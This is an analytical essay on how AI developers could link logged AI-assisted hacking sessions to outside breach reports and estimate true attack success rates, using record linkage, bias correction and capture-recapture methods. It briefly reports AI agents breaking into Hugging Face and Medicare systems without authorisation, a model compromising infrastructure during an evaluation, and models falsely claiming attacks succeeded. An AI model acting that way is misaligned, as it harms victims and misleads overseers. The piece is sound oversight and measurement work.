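Sessions are a poor unit for an attack like this. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to a message board that other agents read. Counting by session might record this as a failure, despite the agent's important contribution, because the break-in happened outside its session. Accounts are also unreliable, because one attacker can open several and several people can use a stolen one. The campaign is usually the best unit for measuring break-ins, while the session suits narrower questions, such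 as whether an exploit ran. A developer can use both units if it records which sessions belong to which campaign.

The next step is to extract details that could appear in both the logs and the outside record.

| Identifier | Why it can produce a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| CVE number | Thousands of people may ask a model about the same new flaw |
| Target's internet address | Cloud companies reassign addresses, and a scaffold can hide the address from the model |
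| File hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) | Changing one character of the file changes the hash |
| Login details | Several attackers may have the same leaked password |
| Date and time | Clocks and time zones differ, and victims may know only the month |

Time zones can hide a match even in a well-documented case. Information Age dates the Medicare breach to about 4–5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. A program that required both records to have the same date would have missed the match. Allowing a difference of a day or two would have avoided the error but also produced more coincidental matches.

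A matching CVE number also doesn't prove that an attacker got a flaw from a developer's model. At the CVE Program's forum, Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom said that organisations sometimes find a flaw internally and then receive the same finding from an outsider months later. If a developer's model found a flaw in March and an attacker used it in June, the attacker may have found it independently. The CVE record doesn't show whether the attacker used the model, because it has no standard field for AI use.

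#### Scoring a possible match

Many linkage programs use a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each identifier, the method needs the probability *m* that two records agree on it when they describe the same attack, and the probability *u* that they agree on it when they describe different attacks. If the records agree on the identifier, the program multiplies the odds of a true match by m/u. If they disagree, it multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

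Suppose a company reports a break-in, and one of the 10,000 suspicious campaigns in a developer's logs was responsible. Before anyone compares the report with the logs, the odds that a given campaign was responsible are about 1 to 10,000. The probabilities below are invented.

| Identifier that agrees | m | u | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | 0.9 | 0.05 | × 18 |
| Activity within three days of the break-in | 0.8 | 0.02 | × 40 |
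| Target's address | 0.6 | 0.0001 | × 6,000 |

For a campaign that agrees on the CVE and the timing, the odds are

18 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.072

If both records show the same flaw and the same week, a person might find the match convincing, but the probability that it is correct is only about 7%. If the target's address also agrees, the odds rise to 432 to 1, or 99.8%.

Both figures are too high for most real cases. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that chance matches on different identifiers are independent, but many people attack a new flaw in the same week, so the CVE and the timing often match together. The example also assumes that the attacker used this developer's model. If the chance of that is one in five, the 7% falls to about 1.4%, while the probability for the match that includes the address is still about 98.9%.

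#### Review and follow-up

The developer could accept matches above 99%, discard those below 1% and have people review the rest. Reviewers can look for details the program ignored and ask the victim, as OpenAI did. They should decide on a match before they learn whether the attack succeeded, because otherwise they might search harder for a match to a famous breach than to an attack that a firewall stopped.

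The developer can then attach the outcome, its source and the date it arrived. It also needs a way to revise the entry. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials. On 27 July it published a fuller reconstruction with findings about customer content, and on 30 July it corrected what it had said about third parties' role. An analyst who used only the first notice would have underestimated the attack.

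An attempt without a reported outcome should remain "unknown". If OpenAI had calculated a success rate on 31 July and counted every unknown as a failure, the failures would have included the Medicare breach. A fair comparison between months would also require following every attempt for the same period, perhaps 180 days, as with recently published flaws.

### Why reported outcomes overstate success

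Companies report break-ins much more often than failed attacks, so the result wouldn't be representative even if the matching were perfect. Many companies never notice the failed attacks, and those that do have little reason to report them.

In an invented case, a developer's customers make 1,000 attempts to break into companies, and 150 succeed.

| | Attempts | Reported by the target | Reporting rate |
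|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Failed | 850 | 15 | 1.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The developer matches all 60 reports to the right sessions. Of these, 45 describe successes, so the success rate in its data is 75%, but the true rate is 15%.

The developer can correct the error by dividing each count by its reporting rate. The 45 reported successes represent 45 / 0.30 = 150, and the 15 reported failures represent 15 / (15/850) = 850. The corrected success rate is

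150 / (150 + 850) = 15%

This works only if the developer knows the reporting rates, and it can't learn them from the reports alone. The rate for failures is especially hard to estimate because it is so small. If the developer assumes that targets report 5% of failures, it will estimate 300 failures and a success rate of 33%. If it assumes 1%, it will estimate 1,500 failures and a success rate of 9%.

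If a developer's logs contain every attempt, the developer doesn't need the reporting rate for failures. It can divide the estimated 150 successes by the 1,000 logged attempts. It still needs the reporting rate for successes, but a rough range is enough to rule out a success rate of 75%. If targets report between 20% and 50% of successful attacks, the true success rate is between 9% and 22.5%, ignoring chance variation.

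A random audit would be better. The developer could select 100 of the 1,000 attempts at random, contact every target and ask it to check its systems. If 15 found a break-in, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 9% to 23%. The developer could also get a first estimate of the reporting rate by counting how many of the 15 had already reported the attack. Some targets would find no sign of a successful attack because they had deleted their logs or hadn't recorded the relevant activity, so the audit would underestimate the success rate.

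The two OpenAI incidents show how much a count can depend on who receives the reports. Hugging Face reported its breach to law enforcement. But in the Medicare case, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had received no formal report of a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A researcher who relied on police records could have missed a breach that the prime minister discussed in public.

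Reporting rates also differ by type of attack. A company will notice if criminals encrypt its files, but it may not notice for years that a spy is reading its email. If spies begin to use a model more often, reported successes could fall even though actual successes are rising. The developer would need a separate reporting rate for each type of attack to see this.

### Estimating attacks that no list contains

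When no developer has a full record of the attempts, researchers can estimate the total from two incomplete lists of attacks. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that a public database lists 200 successful AI-assisted attacks and a security company's files list 150, with 60 attacks on both. The database therefore contains 60 of the company's 150 attacks, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all attacks, its 200 entries imply a total of 500. The general formula is

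N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared entries. The two lists contain 290 different attacks between them, so about 210 would be on neither.

The estimate assumes that an attack on one list is as likely as any other attack to be on the second. Real lists rarely meet this condition, because an attack that locks up a hospital's computers will probably appear on both, while a quiet theft may appear on neither. The following invented figures show how a larger number of attacks could produce the same lists.

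| | Actual attacks | Public database | Company's files | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy attacks | 250 | 150 | 90 | 54 |
| Quiet attacks | 500 | 50 | 60 | 6 |
| All | 750 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row will estimate 500 attacks, a third fewer than the true total. Applying the formula separately to the noisy and quiet attacks gives the right answers, 250 and 500, but the analyst can do this only if both lists record what separates the two groups.

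Copying between lists also makes the estimate too low. If the security company took 30 of the shared entries from the public database, it found only 120 attacks independently, of which 30 were also in the database. Correcting for this raises the estimate from 500 to 800. Lists that cover different places or industries make the estimate too high, because they share few entries even when each is fairly complete within its own area.

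Mistakes in matching records also change the estimate. If the analyst misses 20 of the 60 shared attacks because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises to 750. If the analyst finds all 60 but also wrongly matches 15 other pairs, it falls to 400. A third list would help to estimate how much the lists in each pair depend on each other, but adding more lists would not make it possible to count attacks that nobody is able to notice.

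### Where the outcomes could come from

Besides victims' reports, outcomes could come from decoys, which are machines built to attract attackers. Decoys record failures as well as successes. Planting a different fake password on each decoy also solves much of the matching problem, because finding one of those passwords in a prompt or a tool's output gives the developer very strong evidence that the session involved that decoy. The resulting success rate applies only to decoys, so it can't replace results from defended companies.

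Developers could also ask their approved security customers for outcomes. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now sends some requests that could come from either attackers or defenders through a Cyber Verification Program, so that legitimate defenders can keep using its models. A developer could require users of such a programme to report, after each authorised test, whether they got in and which model and scaffold they used. The developer would then learn about failures as well as successes, with the users' consent.

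Professionals testing consenting clients may succeed more or less often than criminals, so their success rate shouldn't be used as an estimate of the criminal rate. Their results would be most useful for checking what a developer infers from logs. For example, a developer could build a classifier that predicts from a session's log whether the attack worked, then compare 500 predictions with the testers' reports. This would show how often the classifier labels a failed attack a success because the model falsely claimed it had worked. Such false claims were common in the GTG-1002 campaign.

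Bug-bounty verdicts cover both successes and failures, and each report has a number and a date. A bug hunter could let the platform send the verdict to the AI developer, which could match it to the right session with almost no guesswork. The developer should keep the platform's original categories, since reports marked "duplicate" or "informative" can also describe real flaws.

#### What a hash ledger can prove

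For each finding in its public ledger, Anthropic writes a document that records the project, the bug's type and location, when it was found and how to reproduce it. The company then publishes a hash of the document. Before the maintainer hears about the flaw, outsiders can see only the hash and the date. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one published earlier.

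A match proves that Anthropic had written that description by the date it published the hash. If attackers later use the flaw, outsiders can check whether Claude had found it first. Anthropic also keeps withdrawn hashes on the ledger, so it can't publish many guesses and quietly remove the wrong ones.

The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that nobody else knew about it. The fields listed in the document don't include the model or scaffold used to find it. Adding those two fields would let outsiders compare versions of Claude once maintainers had confirmed or rejected its findings. This would take Anthropic very little work, since it already knows both.

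#### Legal duties to report

New laws should produce more records of real attacks. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report a vulnerability in their product when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

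The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. This is closer to a successful outcome than an entry in CISA's catalogue, which can rest on a failed attempt. But each report covers a flaw in a product and doesn't list every victim. Reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so an AI developer can't simply download them and match them to its logs. The final report must include information about the attacker only if the product's maker has it, and the maker often won't know whether the attacker used AI.

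The requirement for a malicious actor may also exclude break-ins that no person intended, such as those by OpenAI's agents. The number of known exploited flaws could rise after September 2026 simply because makers will then have to report them. Anyone comparing 2026 with 2027 will need to allow for this.

Australia is considering whether to require the companies that hold AI logs to report safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that, after a review of the Medicare incident, the government accepted a recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for cyber incidents caused by agents. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the government's statement gives no deadlines or penalties and doesn't define when a model is out of control.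 It is also unclear whether companies would have to report cases where a customer deliberately uses a model to attack someone.

A developer that faces penalties for what it finds in its logs has a reason to search them less thoroughly. HeadTopics reports that Australia plans to reduce this problem by giving some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly. A duty to search would also help, because a law that covers only known incidents wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach before August.

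### Privacy, deleted logs and models without logs

Matching requires comparing customers' private conversations with victims' private breach records. To avoid handing over everything, the two sides could hash the target addresses, exchange only the hashes, and then examine the few records that match.

But ordinary hashes don't protect internet addresses well. The older and still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone with a good computer can hash them all and look up the originals. Adding a secret key before hashing prevents this for anyone without the key. A trusted third party could run the comparison and tell each side only which of its records matched.

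Searching all of a developer's logs would expose far more people to a false match. According to Infobae, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. If such a search covered 300 million records and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 300 false alarms. If the records also contained three real attacks and the search found all of them, 99% of the alarms would be false. Many of the people wrongly flagged could be administrators repairing their own servers or testers with permission to attack.

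Finding no attacks in the logs is reassuring only if the search would have detected one. Anthropic or an outside evaluator could test this by adding logs from simulated break-ins and counting how many the search finds. If it found 95 out of 100 simulated break-ins but no real ones, that would be good evidence that the logs contained few or no real break-ins of the kind simulated.

Developers also have to keep their logs until the outcome is known. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it could still have traced the attack on Hugging Face, which took a week, but it would have had no records left from the Medicare breach when it found the activity about eight weeks later. Short retention therefore reduces the number of matches and overrepresents attacks that victims notice quickly, because more of the slowly noticed ones are lost.

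A developer could reduce this problem without storing every conversation for years. When its classifiers flag a session, it could keep the date, the model, a description of the scaffold, and protected versions of the target's address and any file hashes, then delete the text. These records would allow a later match, but reviewers would have less evidence to reject false matches. The developer would still lose the records of attacks that its classifiers missed.

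Faster monitoring can shorten the delay when the developer runs the agent itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company now watches models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, he said this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, compared with 84 days in the Medicare case. A customer's attack is harder to catch this way because the final steps may happen on a computer that OpenAI can't monitor.

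The developer of an open-weight model may have no logs, because attackers can download the model and run it on their own hardware. An outside outcome that matches nothing in Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs therefore doesn't show that the attacker worked without AI. If skilled attackers move from hosted models to open ones, the success rate in the hosted models' logs could fall even if those attackers succeed as often as before.

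### Comparing real attacks with tests before release

With enough matched outcomes, a developer could check whether its pre-release tests predict what users achieve. It would need to compare each test with real attempts at the same task. For a test in which a model writes an exploit for a known flaw, that means real attempts to write such exploits, not whole campaigns that begin with a phishing email.

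It would also have to separate easy and hard targets. In this invented example, attackers use a newer model mainly against well-defended companies.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy targets | 160 of 800 attempts succeed (20%) | 60 of 200 succeed (30%) |
| Hard targets | 4 of 200 succeed (2%) | 40 of 800 succeed (5%) |
| All targets | 164 of 1,000 succeed (16.4%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |

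The newer model does better against both easy and hard targets but has a lower overall success rate. If each model had made half its attempts against easy targets and half against hard ones, the success rates would have been 11% for the older model and 17.5% for the newer one. These adjusted rates are the ones to compare with the test results, provided the tests also weight easy and hard tasks equally.

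Results should also be split by scaffold, because the same model can behave very differently in different software. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. The test measured how often the model misbehaved, not how well it could hack, but an average across the two setups would have been inaccurate for both.

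Developers can often recognise a scaffold from its fixed instructions and the list of tools it gives the model. They could then rerun their tests with the scaffolds that attackers use most. If real success rates rise while the model stays the same, better scaffolds are one likely cause, though attackers may also have become more skilled or chosen easier targets.

Safeguards complicate the comparison because OpenAI switched some of them off for its hacking tests. A developer may also close an account halfway through an attack. The developer should record that attempt as interrupted, not failed, because otherwise the model would look less capable each time the developer got better at catching misuse.

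Even after these adjustments, a real success rate will rarely equal a test score, and it doesn't need to. Suppose three successive models pass 20%, 40% and 60% of the test's tasks, and comparable real attacks succeed in 2%, 4% and 6% of cases. The test is a useful guide because real success has risen in proportion to the score. If the real rates were 2%, 7% and 3%, the developer would have little reason to trust a prediction for a fourth model based on its test score.

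The main difficulty is collecting enough outcomes. If a developer divided the 60 matched reports in the earlier example among five models and four scaffolds, each group would have an average of three. The developer would need nearly 700 attempts with known outcomes for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 15%, by the usual statistical standard. Few developers are likely to collect that many from victims alone, so they would probably have to add results from approved testers and decoys, analyzing each source separately.
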